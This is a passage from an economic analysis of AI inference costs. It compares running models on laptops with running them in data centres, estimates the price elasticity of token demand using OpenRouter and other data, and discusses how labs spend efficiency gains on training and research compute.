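These savings come mainly from using a smaller model, as the researchers acknowledge, and a data centre can run small models too, with much less energy. Handling one request at a time, the B200 produced 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max. Handling 64 at a time made the B200 another 11 to 20 times as efficient. For gpt-oss-120b, the M4 Max therefore used about 31 times as much energy per correct answer as a B200 handling 64 requests at a time. That comparison covers only the processors, so including the energy used by cooling and the rest of the data centre would narrow the gap, though surely not close it.

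Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculated the cost savings using OpenRouter's prices, which are what hosts charge to run these models in data centres, so the savings don't reflect the cost of owning a Mac.

### How soon frontier ability reaches home hardware

Epoch AI estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 about eight months earlier. Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, and it warns that the real lag may be longer than estimated because models may be tuned to score well on benchmarks.

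Tunguz puts the lag at only three to four months for a laptop and 23 months for a phone. The phone figure is based on Google's Gemma 4 E4B matching GPT-4o on one test of short programming exercises, so it is weak evidence about general ability. In AI Engineer (2026), the speaker Ahmad Osman gives a slower forecast. He expects a future model as capable as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, roughly 18 months after the forecast. He calls this estimate conservative, but rising memory prices could cause delays.

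Epoch AI estimates that most AI abilities become available on home computers several months after hosting companies start selling them cheaply. By then, the labs have lost most of the premium they could charge for that level of ability, so a customer who switches to running a model on a laptop mainly takes revenue from hosting companies and data centres.

### When a local machine is cheaper

Suppose a $3,600 machine lasts three years, generates 50 tokens a second and draws 240 watts, with electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The machine costs $3.29 a day whether or not anyone uses it. Electricity adds 3.6 cents for each hour of use, in which it generates 0.18 million tokens. Therefore:

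*cost per million tokens = ($3.29 ÷ hours of use per day + $0.036) ÷ 0.18*

A shared server rents for $4 an hour and also gives each request 50 tokens a second. Counting only output tokens, the costs are:

| Machine | Use | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shared server | 64 requests at a time | $0.35 |
| Shared server | 16 requests at a time | $1.39 |
| Shared server | 1 request at a time | $22.22 |
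| Local machine, bought for this work | 24 hours a day | $0.96 |
| Local machine, bought for this work | 8 hours a day | $2.48 |
| Local machine, bought for this work | 1 hour a day | $18.47 |
| Local machine, already owned | Any | $0.20 |

The busy server is cheaper than a local machine bought to run the model, however long that machine runs. With 16 requests at a time, the server is still cheaper unless the local machine generates text for more than about 15 hours a day. But a machine its owner already has for other reasons is cheaper than all of these options, because the only extra cost is electricity.

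At market prices, too, renting access to gpt-oss-120b is cheaper than running it locally. OpenRouter charged $0.60 per million output tokens for it in August 2025. To match that price, the local machine would have to run all day and generate 80 tokens a second instead of 50. The local machine would be cheaper than a closed model priced at, say, $10 per million tokens if it ran for two hours a day. But a buyer willing to use gpt-oss-120b would save even more by renting access to it.

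Most people also use too few tokens for the saving to matter. Someone who asks 50 questions and gets 500-token answers keeps the machine busy for about eight minutes a day. A host would charge about $5.50 a year for that daily use, and producing the same answers on a laptop would use nearly $2 of electricity.

An app maker has a much stronger reason to use local models. If it has ten million such users on a flat fee, hosting costs it $55 million a year. Running the model on users' devices avoids that bill, and the users pay for the electricity. Many of those devices already have suitable chips. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Hazy Research, Stanford, 2025) points out that millions of local devices contain AI processors that sit idle most of the day.

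An office server falls in between. If a company's staff send it 16 requests at a time for eight hours and it sits idle overnight, the $4-an-hour server costs $4.17 per million tokens. Companies that pay this usually have reasons other than price, and DSHR's Blog (2026) lists keeping business data in-house, seeing and controlling costs, and not depending on a lab that could cut off access. In *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, Mitchell (2026) expects routine, sensitive and time-critical work to move closer to the user and cloud AI to remain.

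### Whether local use could strand data centres

In September 2026 the investment bank Jefferies argued that cheaper small models could lead companies to use more AI while sending less of the work to the cloud. Banks and other companies with sensitive data already have a reason to keep AI work in-house, and lower costs would lead others to do the same. 华尔街见闻, which summarised the report, says Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft may together spend $990 billion on capital expenditure in 2027. If demand for centralised computing grows more slowly than that spending assumes, Jefferies thinks some data centres could become stranded assets that never earn back their cost. Jefferies also cited signs of less congestion on Anthropic's servers.

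There is little direct evidence that companies are running small models on local machines on a large scale. The Tribune reported in June that Jefferies had quoted a claim that companies were pulling AI work "back onto local corporate servers". Jefferies attributed the claim to "AI feedback it received", so it is unclear who made it. The claim was about GLM-5.2, which is far too large for a laptop. A company that runs this model on its own servers moves work away from a cloud provider but still has to buy powerful processors.

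Jefferies relied heavily on work by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. According to 华尔街见闻, that work shows that small models cut energy and computing costs by 50 to 85 per cent. Data centres can get most of that saving too, so it is a reason to use small models but not necessarily to run them locally.

Klement (2026), an investment strategist at Panmure Liberum, goes further than Jefferies in *If this is true, the hyperscalers are toast*, arguing that small models can already replace data centres in four out of five uses. That figure depends on picking the best small model for each question with hindsight. Klement also writes that local models do about seven times as much work per watt as large models in the cloud, but that figure comes from comparing an iPhone with workstation chips running the same small model. The B200, a data-centre chip, does 1.4 times as much work per watt as Apple's M4 Max.

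The main objection to both arguments is that short questions are only part of the work data centres do. Agentic accounts produced 76 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in October 2026. If the other 24 per cent were all short questions, and a router that was 80 per cent accurate moved about 65 per cent of them to laptops, data centres would lose only about 16 per cent of the tokens. The share of computing lost might be somewhat larger, because much of what agents send is cached and so takes less computing. The labs might even gain if the people who moved were on free plans, because the labs would save computing without losing fees.

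Agents are much harder to run locally. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried 245 multi-step tasks on a Mac and on a server with eight Nvidia H100s. MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, completed 37.5 per cent of the terminal tasks on the Mac and 39.7 per cent on the server, but the Mac took about 11 times as long. At that rate, a job that takes half an hour in a data centre would take five and a half hours on the Mac, which is too slow for a programmer waiting for the result but might do for work left to run overnight. Klement concedes that small models are still weak at agentic work, with success rates below 50 per cent.

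The largest open-weight models also need more memory than an ordinary computer has. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB even when each parameter is stored in only 4 bits. 华尔街见闻 reported in September that four Mac Studios working together had run a model of that size, so it can be done outside a data centre, but few people will buy four computers to avoid paying a hosting provider.

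Training will also stay in data centres, but that may protect only a small part of their demand. The bank Nordea estimates that inference already accounts for roughly 90 per cent of the electricity AI data centres use.

The labs are still short of capacity. ServerNews' *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed deals for hundreds of megawatts and even gigawatts over the previous year, were now also interested in deals for 20 to 30 megawatts. Patience describes a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. There could still be a surplus once the data centres now under construction open, but in the meantime the usage limits give customers a good reason to try running models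 themselves.

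## How total usage and spending respond when prices fall

Cheaper models reduce total spending on AI only if usage rises too little to offset the lower price. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each 1 per cent fall in price. With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles usage and leaves spending unchanged. With an elasticity of 0.5, usage rises by only 41 per cent and spending falls by 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, usage nearly triples and spending rises by 41 per cent.

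### Jevons and coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that efficient engines and furnaces would not make Britain's coal last longer. In one of his examples, Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold.

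However, railways were spreading in those years and would have needed a lot of iron anyway. Jevons's figures show that coal use rose after furnaces improved, but they don't show how much of the rise the better furnaces caused. Nearly all the evidence about AI has the same problem.

Later research on energy has mostly found weaker effects. Economists call the extra use that offsets an efficiency saving the rebound, and the Jevons paradox is a rebound of more than 100 per cent. Steve Sorrell's 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre concluded that the direct rebound for household heating and motoring in rich countries was probably below 30 per cent. An improvement that should save 100 units of fuel would then save more than 70. Use of lighting responded far more, over a much longer period. Tunguz (2026) notes in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that the amount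 of light people used rose 25,000-fold while spending on it stayed flat as a share of the economy.

Almost any product sells more when it gets cheaper, so a rise in token counts doesn't prove the Jevons paradox, though commentators often treat it as proof. Jevons's claim was about total use of the resource, which here is computing.

### Efficiency gains and markup cuts

A short derivation shows why lab revenue and computing can move in opposite directions. Suppose that the number of tokens people buy, *Q*, depends on the price, *p*:

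*Q = A × p^(−e)*

Here *e* is the elasticity, and *A* stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of users and the quality of the models. The price is the cost of computing a token multiplied by the seller's markup:

*p = m × w × k*

where *m* is the markup, *w* is the rent for a unit of computing and *k* is the amount of computing each token takes. Multiplying price by quantity gives total spending, and multiplying computing per token by quantity gives total computing:

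*spending = p × Q = A × p^(1−e)*

*computing = k × Q = A × (m × w)^(−e) × k^(1−e)*

If engineers reduce *k*, each token needs less computing but people buy more tokens. Total computing rises only if *e* is greater than 1, which is Jevons's case. If competition reduces *m*, each token needs as much computing as before, so total computing rises with usage. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its old level when *k* or *m* halves.

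| Change | Elasticity | Tokens | Lab revenue | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per token halves | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Computing per token halves | 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Markup halves | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Markup halves | 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

The third row matters most to the argument about cheap models. In it, competition cuts the labs' revenue by 29 per cent, and global demand for computing rises by 41 per cent.

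A high elasticity doesn't necessarily protect a lab's profit. Suppose a lab charges four times its computing costs and takes in $100 million, so it spends $25 million on computing and has $75 million left for everything else. If it halves that markup and the elasticity is 1.5, it sells nearly three times as many tokens. Revenue rises to $141 million, but computing costs rise to $71 million, so the lab has slightly less left than before.

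Real price falls combine both causes. If the price falls by a factor *P* and computing per unit of output falls by a factor *K*, total computing stays level when *P^e = K*, or:

*break-even elasticity for computing = log K ÷ log P*

In mathematics, where Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly falls in price and computation at 11.7-fold and 3.3-fold, an elasticity of just 0.5 would keep total computation level. For their science questions (5.3-fold and 3.2-fold), it would have to be 0.7. Spending needs an elasticity of 1 in both cases. (Output here means answers of a given quality, not tokens.)

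Demirer and colleagues give the usual condition for the paradox, an elasticity above 1, but their derivation assumes that price equals cost. This makes the condition too strict for a market where competition is also reducing sellers' markups. The derivation here is also incomplete, because it holds the rent for computing constant. If data centres are full, extra demand pushes up rents, which raises the price of tokens and limits the growth in usage.

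### Estimates of the elasticity

Demirer and colleagues studied the effect of price by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Expensive models are usually better than cheap ones, so comparing different models would mix the effects of price and quality. The study used 32,539 daily observations of how many tokens each host sold of each model on OpenRouter, and controlled for speed, delay and the length of text the host accepted. Prices varied because hosts changed what they charged and because hosts entered or left the market.

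Their result depended heavily on how well they controlled for quality. The elasticity was 0.55 when they controlled only for the date, and 1.08 when they also controlled for lasting differences between models. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, compares hosts of the same model on the same day and also controls for each host's usual popularity for that model. Its 95 per cent range is about 0.7 to 1.5, so even this narrow elasticity could be above or below 1.

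The elasticity for the whole market should be lower than for a single host, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts. Suppose ten hosts each sell 100 tokens and one cuts its price by 10 per cent. It now sells 111, but nine of the extra 11 tokens come from competitors and only two are new demand. If all ten hosts make the same cut, none takes customers from the others, and each sells 102. An elasticity of 1.1 for one host is then only 0.2 for the market. Demirer and colleagues don't know the real split, but they conclude that their results count against a Jevons effect in the short run. Part of the response they measured may not reflect customers' choices, since OpenRouter's software tends to choose cheap hosts when it makes the selection.

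*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) estimated the elasticity for products from different labs. This New York University study covers 53 models from August 2025 to February 2026. Hardly any of them changed price, and only about 0.02 per cent of the variation in prices came from a model's own price moving over time, far too little to measure a response. Lisk therefore grouped the models into 20 products, such as one lab's flagships or another's cheap models, and used the average price customers paid in each group. That raised the share to 23 per cent, but the average also falls when customers pick a cheaper model within the group, even if no price has changed. To deal with this, Lisk used only the part of each price that could be predicted from the number and quality of competing products.

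The estimated elasticity of 0.78 rests on the assumption that the whole market was always twice as large as observed usage. If the market was only 1.5 times as large as observed usage, the elasticity becomes 1.10. The method also cannot show whether low prices enlarged the market, because the assumed market grows in step with usage every week.

Lisk's more robust finding is that customers rarely switched between open-weight and closed models when prices changed. When one product's price rose by 10 per cent, use of other products of the same kind rose by about 1.3 per cent on average, while use of products of the other kind rose by less than 0.1 per cent. Price alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the surge in open-weight models that began around the time Lisk's data end, and improvements in the models probably contributed more.

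Aubakirova and Midha found a much weaker response in OpenRouter's traffic. Models that cost 10 per cent less had about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. Tunguz (2025) took this to mean that closed labs keep their pricing power for critical work. But the study compares different models, so it has the same flaw as Demirer and colleagues' figure of 0.55, but more severely. If good models are both expensive and popular, price will appear to matter less than it does.

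Between 27 July and 14 August 2026, OpenAI heavily discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, and left a third, Sol, at its list price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol. General growth in demand for OpenAI's models can't explain a difference that large. Customers clearly respond when a well-known lab announces a big discount, though perhaps they barely notice the small daily price changes that Demirer and colleagues studied. However, most of the share that OpenAI gained came from other labs, so these figures don't show that total usage rose nearly as much.

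### Why the response may grow over time

When prices fall, customers can't use many more tokens until they find new uses for them. Demirer and colleagues point out that firms take time to decide whether to adopt AI and how widely. A price cut could therefore have little effect on usage at first but a large effect over several years.

Lower prices can also make new kinds of work affordable. Suppose an automated nightly check of a company's code uses 20 million tokens and saves $10 of an engineer's time. The check costs $20 at $1 per million tokens and $12 at 60 cents, so the company doesn't run it at either price. At 40 cents it costs $8, and the company starts to use 600 million extra tokens a month. Because usage can jump once the price falls far enough, an elasticity measured in one price range may be useless in another. MacroMicro, a financial data site, expects agents to open up many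 such uses, since they can consume 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as simpler workflows.

Some customers have no extra work to give AI models when prices fall. CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), which summarises an analysis by OpenRouter, reports that large companies tend to keep the money they save, while growing companies whose main product relies on AI tend to use more. The market's overall response therefore depends on which group buys more tokens. As prices fall, the growing companies' share of usage should increase, which would raise the overall price elasticity until they also run out of profitable uses.

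### Tokens and spending in 2026

According to OpenRouter's figures, paid token use grew much faster than spending in 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between the week of 5 January and the week of 16 November, token use rose 44-fold, the average price fell 83 per cent and spending rose 7.6-fold. Most of the growth in spending came early. In the latest four weeks, customers used 39 per cent more tokens than in the previous four but spent about the same amount.

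OpenRouter also publishes an elasticity measure based on these figures. It was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to 16 November. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) argues that the case for increased usage making up for falling prices is weakening, and mistakenly says that the elasticity is approaching zero. Growth in spending has approached zero, while the elasticity has fallen towards 1, the value at which spending stays level as prices fall. An elasticity of zero would mean that customers were using no more tokens than before and spending was falling as fast as prices.

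The larger problem is that the measure attributes all growth in usage to lower prices. In the spending equation, *A* grows whenever more people adopt AI or models improve. Spending rose 7.6-fold, so the true elasticity was above 1 only if usage would have grown less than 7.6-fold at constant prices. Nobody knows how much it would have grown, and the answer makes a great difference:

| Growth in usage if prices had not changed | Implied elasticity |
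|---|---|
| None | 2.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.5 |
| 7.6-fold | 1.0 |
| 15-fold | 0.6 |

Growth of around sevenfold is plausible. In Lisk's sample, weekly usage tripled in the 26 weeks to February 2026, a pace that would produce a sevenfold rise over the 45 weeks of OpenRouter's comparison. Falling prices caused some of that earlier growth too, so it doesn't show how much usage would have grown without them. There is other evidence, though, that usage grows strongly without price cuts. Demirer and colleagues found that total use of OpenRouter in 2025 stayed close to its trend through nearly every major launch, including those of cheap models. The exception was the partly free Grok Code Fast 1.

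Tunguz reports a longer series from Ramp, in which token use by its business customers rose 85-fold between January 2025 and November 2026, while their spending on AI rose 29-fold. For a shorter period, Tunguz calculates an elasticity of 4.3 from an 11.1-fold rise in tokens and a 43 per cent fall in price. But spending rose 4.7-fold in that period, which implies that the average token became 58 per cent cheaper. Using that fall in price instead gives an elasticity of 2.8. Both estimates assume that companies would not have increased their use of AI at all if prices had stayed the same, which is very unlikely.

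Neither source covers the whole market. OpenRouter's series leaves out subscriptions, purchases directly from labs, free models and customers who use their own lab accounts. Corporate card data omits large direct contracts and sales through cloud marketplaces, which Tunguz says bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

### The November figures

EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that from October to November, paid token use rose 79 per cent, the average price fell 39 per cent and spending rose 8 per cent. Spending had risen 40 per cent in October.

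EconoTimes names no source for these numbers. OpenRouter's data are the most likely origin, because OpenRouter sells both of the models that EconoTimes singles out for higher usage, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017. The DeepSeek model was by far the most popular on the platform. The same article gives processor rents and memory chip prices, so the figures may come from an investment firm's monthly survey of the industry. They don't match OpenRouter's own four-week comparison, in which usage rose 39 per cent and spending was flat, though the two cover different dates. They also don't match OpenRouter's total daily traffic, including free tokens, which grew by less than a fifth between October and the week to 22 November. Perhaps many tokens that were free in October were paid for in November, in which case part of the 79 per cent increase was existing usage that hadn't been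 counted while it was free.

Even if the figures are right, a 79 per cent rise in usage and a 39 per cent fall in price don't establish an elasticity. The correct formula, which uses logarithms, gives 1.2, but this only describes how two averages changed. Dividing 79 by 39 gives about 2, which wrongly suggests a large increase in spending because this shortcut works only for small changes. After a 39 per cent fall in price, usage has to rise by 64 per cent just to keep spending level.

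To see why, suppose that existing customers buy 100 trillion tokens a month at $1 per million and spend $100 million. The next month they do the same and no seller changes a price, but new customers buy 79 trillion tokens from a simple model at 10 cents per million, for $7.9 million. Usage has risen 79 per cent, the average price has fallen 40 per cent and spending has risen 8 per cent. These are almost exactly the reported figures, and the formula again gives an elasticity of about 1.2, although nobody in the example responded to a price cut.

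Something like this probably did happen. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded list prices daily and found that 309 of the 374 paid models, or 83 per cent, kept the same price all month. Sellers made 129 cuts and 123 increases. These counts weight all models equally, so a few cuts to popular models could still have mattered. But a 39 per cent fall in the average is hard to explain without a large shift in usage towards cheap models such as DeepSeek's and Tencent's.

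Customers may have chosen those models because they had become good enough, not because they were cheaper. The amount of work done per token may also have changed. If a cheap model uses twice as many tokens to finish a job, a customer who switches to it doubles their token count without getting more work done.

The effect on data centres is even less certain. If every token took the same amount of computing, computing would have risen as much as tokens did, by 79 per cent. But tokens from small models take less. Tencent says Hy4 Flash uses only 12 billion of its 224 billion parameters at a time, according to EconoTimes. If the cheap models had the same markup as the rest and computing rents stayed constant, computing would have risen only as much as spending, by 8 per cent. The true figure is probably between the two, because hosts of open-weight models tend to have thinner markups than closed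 labs.

### Whether cheap models enlarge the market

Some large financial firms think falling prices are good for the industry as a whole. According to Mills, Citadel Securities found that lower prices per token were encouraging usage and that total spending on AI was rising. Morgan Stanley expects competition from Chinese labs to increase demand for computing by bringing in customers who could not afford AI before. Morgan Stanley's claim is easier to defend because, if Chinese competition lowers prices mainly by cutting markups, any increase in usage raises demand for computing, even when the labs lose revenue.

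MacroMicro argues that cheap Chinese models threaten the frontier labs' ability to charge a premium but not total demand for computing. It reports that average token prices had fallen about 40 per cent since late June 2026, yet companies that used AI heavily increased their spending per employee by nearly 50 per cent in July. This is weak evidence, because a company can enter the group of heavy users by increasing its spending, and the group's figures do not cover companies that cut back.

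Silicon Data's Token Expenditure Index tracks the average price of a token. Fortune (2026) misread it in June, reporting that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, and Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, described the trend as the Jevons paradox in action. The index's doubling meant only that the average token had become more expensive. Total spending may well have doubled too, but the index does not measure it.

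*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) argues that usage is rising about as fast as prices are falling, so cheaper tokens will not by themselves increase revenue enough to pay for the data centres. Google, for example, processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago. But that total probably includes tokens used in Search and other products that Google doesn't sell by the token, so multiplying it by list prices would not give Google's revenue. The argument also depends on which price Dubach means, because the average price buyers pay can fall much more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability.

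Large companies seem to have behaved differently from OpenRouter's customers, at least in early 2026. YipitData, a market research firm, found no meaningful change in the prices companies paid for models through the big cloud providers, and these companies were moving more of their usage to high-end models. Combining its cloud and OpenRouter data, YipitData calculated that the average price per token had fallen by only 6 per cent since the start of the year, compared with 39 per cent in the second half of 2025. A collapse in OpenRouter's average price is therefore a poor guide to what large companies pay.

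Anthropic's revenue also kept rising as its prices came under pressure. Tunguz, citing the company's stock-market filing, reports that revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The filing's nine-month total implies about $16.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first two quarters combined. Earlier, in November 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reduced the cost of each task, and the company's quarterly sales growth then rose from 48 to 132 per cent. Tunguz infers from this an elasticity well above 1. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, and some of the new revenue must have come from competitors. The episode is good evidence that a lab can cut the cost of a task and still increase its revenue, but not that price cuts increase spending across the market.

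Spending can rise even if the elasticity is low, as long as demand grows quickly for other reasons. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the average price falls by 83 per cent, as it did on OpenRouter. Spending would fall by 58 per cent if nothing else changed, but a 2.4-fold rise in underlying demand would restore it. Menlo Ventures' estimate that company spending on AI deployment more than quadrupled in a year suggests that demand has recently grown faster than that. The pessimists' case is therefore stronger as a prediction for when adoption slows than as an account of 2026.

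Total spending could rise or fall even if token volume grows as forecast. MacroMicro cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that global use will grow more than 24-fold by 2030, to about 120 quadrillion tokens a month. If that takes four years, total spending will grow as long as the average price falls by less than about 55 per cent a year. OpenRouter's average price fell much faster than that in 2026, but the price large companies paid for models in the cloud hardly changed in the first months of the year.

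## How labs spend efficiency gains on stronger models and longer tasks

Labs buy computing as well as sell it, and they respond to efficiency gains differently from their customers. A firm that wants its contracts translated gains nothing from using more computing than the job needs, but a lab that can train last year's model with a sixth of the computation can spend the same money on training a stronger one.

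Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that computing costs were plummeting but usage was rising faster, so total spending kept climbing. Axios called this a classic Jevons paradox. Some of the spending, however, comes from labs using cheaper computing to improve what they sell.

### Why cheaper training can justify a larger budget

A simple formula shows when a lab should spend more. Suppose that a model's earnings, after the cost of serving customers, are:

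*earnings = V × (E × C)^s*

Here *C* is what the lab spends on computing for training and research, and *E* is how efficiently it uses that computing. *V* stands for everything else that affects earnings, including how long the model stays ahead of its rivals. The exponent *s*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly earnings respond to extra computing. The lab should raise *C* until the last dollar spent earns back exactly one dollar, which happens when:

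*C = (s × V × E^s)^(1 ÷ (1 − s))*

The table shows how a sixfold gain in efficiency, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues for one year, would change the best budget.

| *s* | Best budget if *V* stays the same | Best budget if *V* halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times as large | 0.7 times as large |
| 1/3 | 2.4 times as large | 0.9 times as large |
| 0.5 | 6 times as large | 1.5 times as large |

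If only efficiency changes, the lab should always spend more. But efficient methods also help rivals. If rivals catch up in half the time and *V* halves as a result, the lab should spend less unless earnings respond strongly to better models. No public data determine *s*, so it is unclear which row describes the labs. If customers would pay nothing extra for a better model, the lab could train the old one for a sixth of the money.

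Some efficient methods also work best in large training runs, so a lab has to train at large scale to get their full benefit. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. In its example, a mixture of experts makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

### How much recent progress needed more computing

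On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, of which better algorithms and data supplied 0.297. By their equation, the other 0.253 units required about 4.5 times as much training computation each year (0.253 ÷ 0.168 is 1.5, and e^1.5 is about 4.5). If labs had kept computation constant, the best models would still have improved a little over half as fast. Instead, labs used the efficiency gain and bought more computing as well. The split between better methods and more computation is approximate because 0.168, the equation's coefficient for computation, is uncertain.

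More recent evidence gives algorithms a larger role. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the count covers all stages of training. A commenter on that post replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26.

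A training run of 10^26 operations would use a small part of Anthropic's computing budget. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the run would take 69 million GPU-hours and cost about $139 million at $2 an hour. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, so the run would account for less than 2 per cent of six months' spending. The real cost could be several times higher, because some stages of training use processors much less efficiently, but it would still be a small part of the total.

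A lab may need many processors even if its training runs are small. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. To find a method that makes the final run cheaper, researchers have to test many others that fail, and they need fairly large experiments to learn whether one will work at full size. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of this research, even if training runs barely grow, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

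Kaplan's disclosure is less encouraging for the labs' profits. If the final training run costs only a few hundred million dollars, a competitor that learns the method can afford to repeat the run without paying for the failed experiments.

### Reinforcement learning and the jump in pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

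Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without any improvement in pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149.

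This kind of training gets more expensive as tasks get longer, because every attempt requires inference. If an attempt grows from 10,000 tokens to a million, the same number of attempts requires 100 times as many tokens. Cheaper inference therefore lets a lab train on longer tasks for the same budget.

Pretraining has also started to improve quickly again, at least at OpenAI. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the losses of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR. Their loss on the same sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

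Before that, pretraining had hardly improved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, a concern raised by the philosopher Toby Ord.

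The acceleration's implications for computing demand depend on its cause. If OpenAI found better methods, each dollar of pretraining now buys more, which strengthens the case for larger runs but does not show that OpenAI has carried them out. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and train on the computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. If so, part of the acceleration came from using more computing power, and it should fade once OpenAI has caught up.

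Better methods and bigger training runs both reduce loss, so a falling loss fits either explanation. gw's explanation fits the timing well. According to Radar Digital, general measures of ability have accelerated much less than the fall in loss, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not imply a sevenfold faster rise in the abilities customers will pay for.

### How labs divide their computing

Anthropic's stock-market filing gives the best recent evidence. Downing reports that most of the $8.9 billion went on research and development, and that Anthropic estimates less than a third went on serving customers. By that estimate, serving customers cost less than $3 billion, while revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion.

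More efficient inference would therefore reduce Anthropic's demand for processors less than one might expect. If Anthropic halved the computing needed to serve its customers, it would free less than a sixth of its total computing capacity, and its researchers would probably use that.

The split is consistent with Deloitte's forecast that inference would account for two-thirds of AI computing in 2026. Labs are only part of the market, and much of the computing they use for research is also inference, including generating a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning and running research agents.

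EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports Anthropic's estimate that, in one week in July, AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of its research computing and safety work about 6 per cent. AI-driven research is a fairly new source of demand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents, and says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, but if agents make experiments easier to set up, researchers will want computing for more of them.

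Efficiency gains haven't led Anthropic or OpenAI to spend less on computing overall. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending at $433 million in 2023 and at an annualised rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

The way labs divide computing between research and customers could change for political reasons. Kaplan and Pachocki both wrote their posts for a debate about "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast labs develop stronger models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing that labs devote to making models more capable. In its illustrative example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and serving customers takes 51 per cent. A lab under such a rule might keep all its processors, but it would have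 far more capacity to sell, which would push prices down.

### Why the best answers cost more each year

Customers can also use efficiency gains to get better results by letting a model reason for longer or giving an agent a bigger job. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model through a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, although the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. Both can happen because a small gain in score at the frontier may require much more computing. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

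Hardware also got about 30 per cent cheaper each year in this period. If markups stayed the same, even a threefold rise in cost, the low end of that range, would mean that the amount of computing rose more than fourfold.

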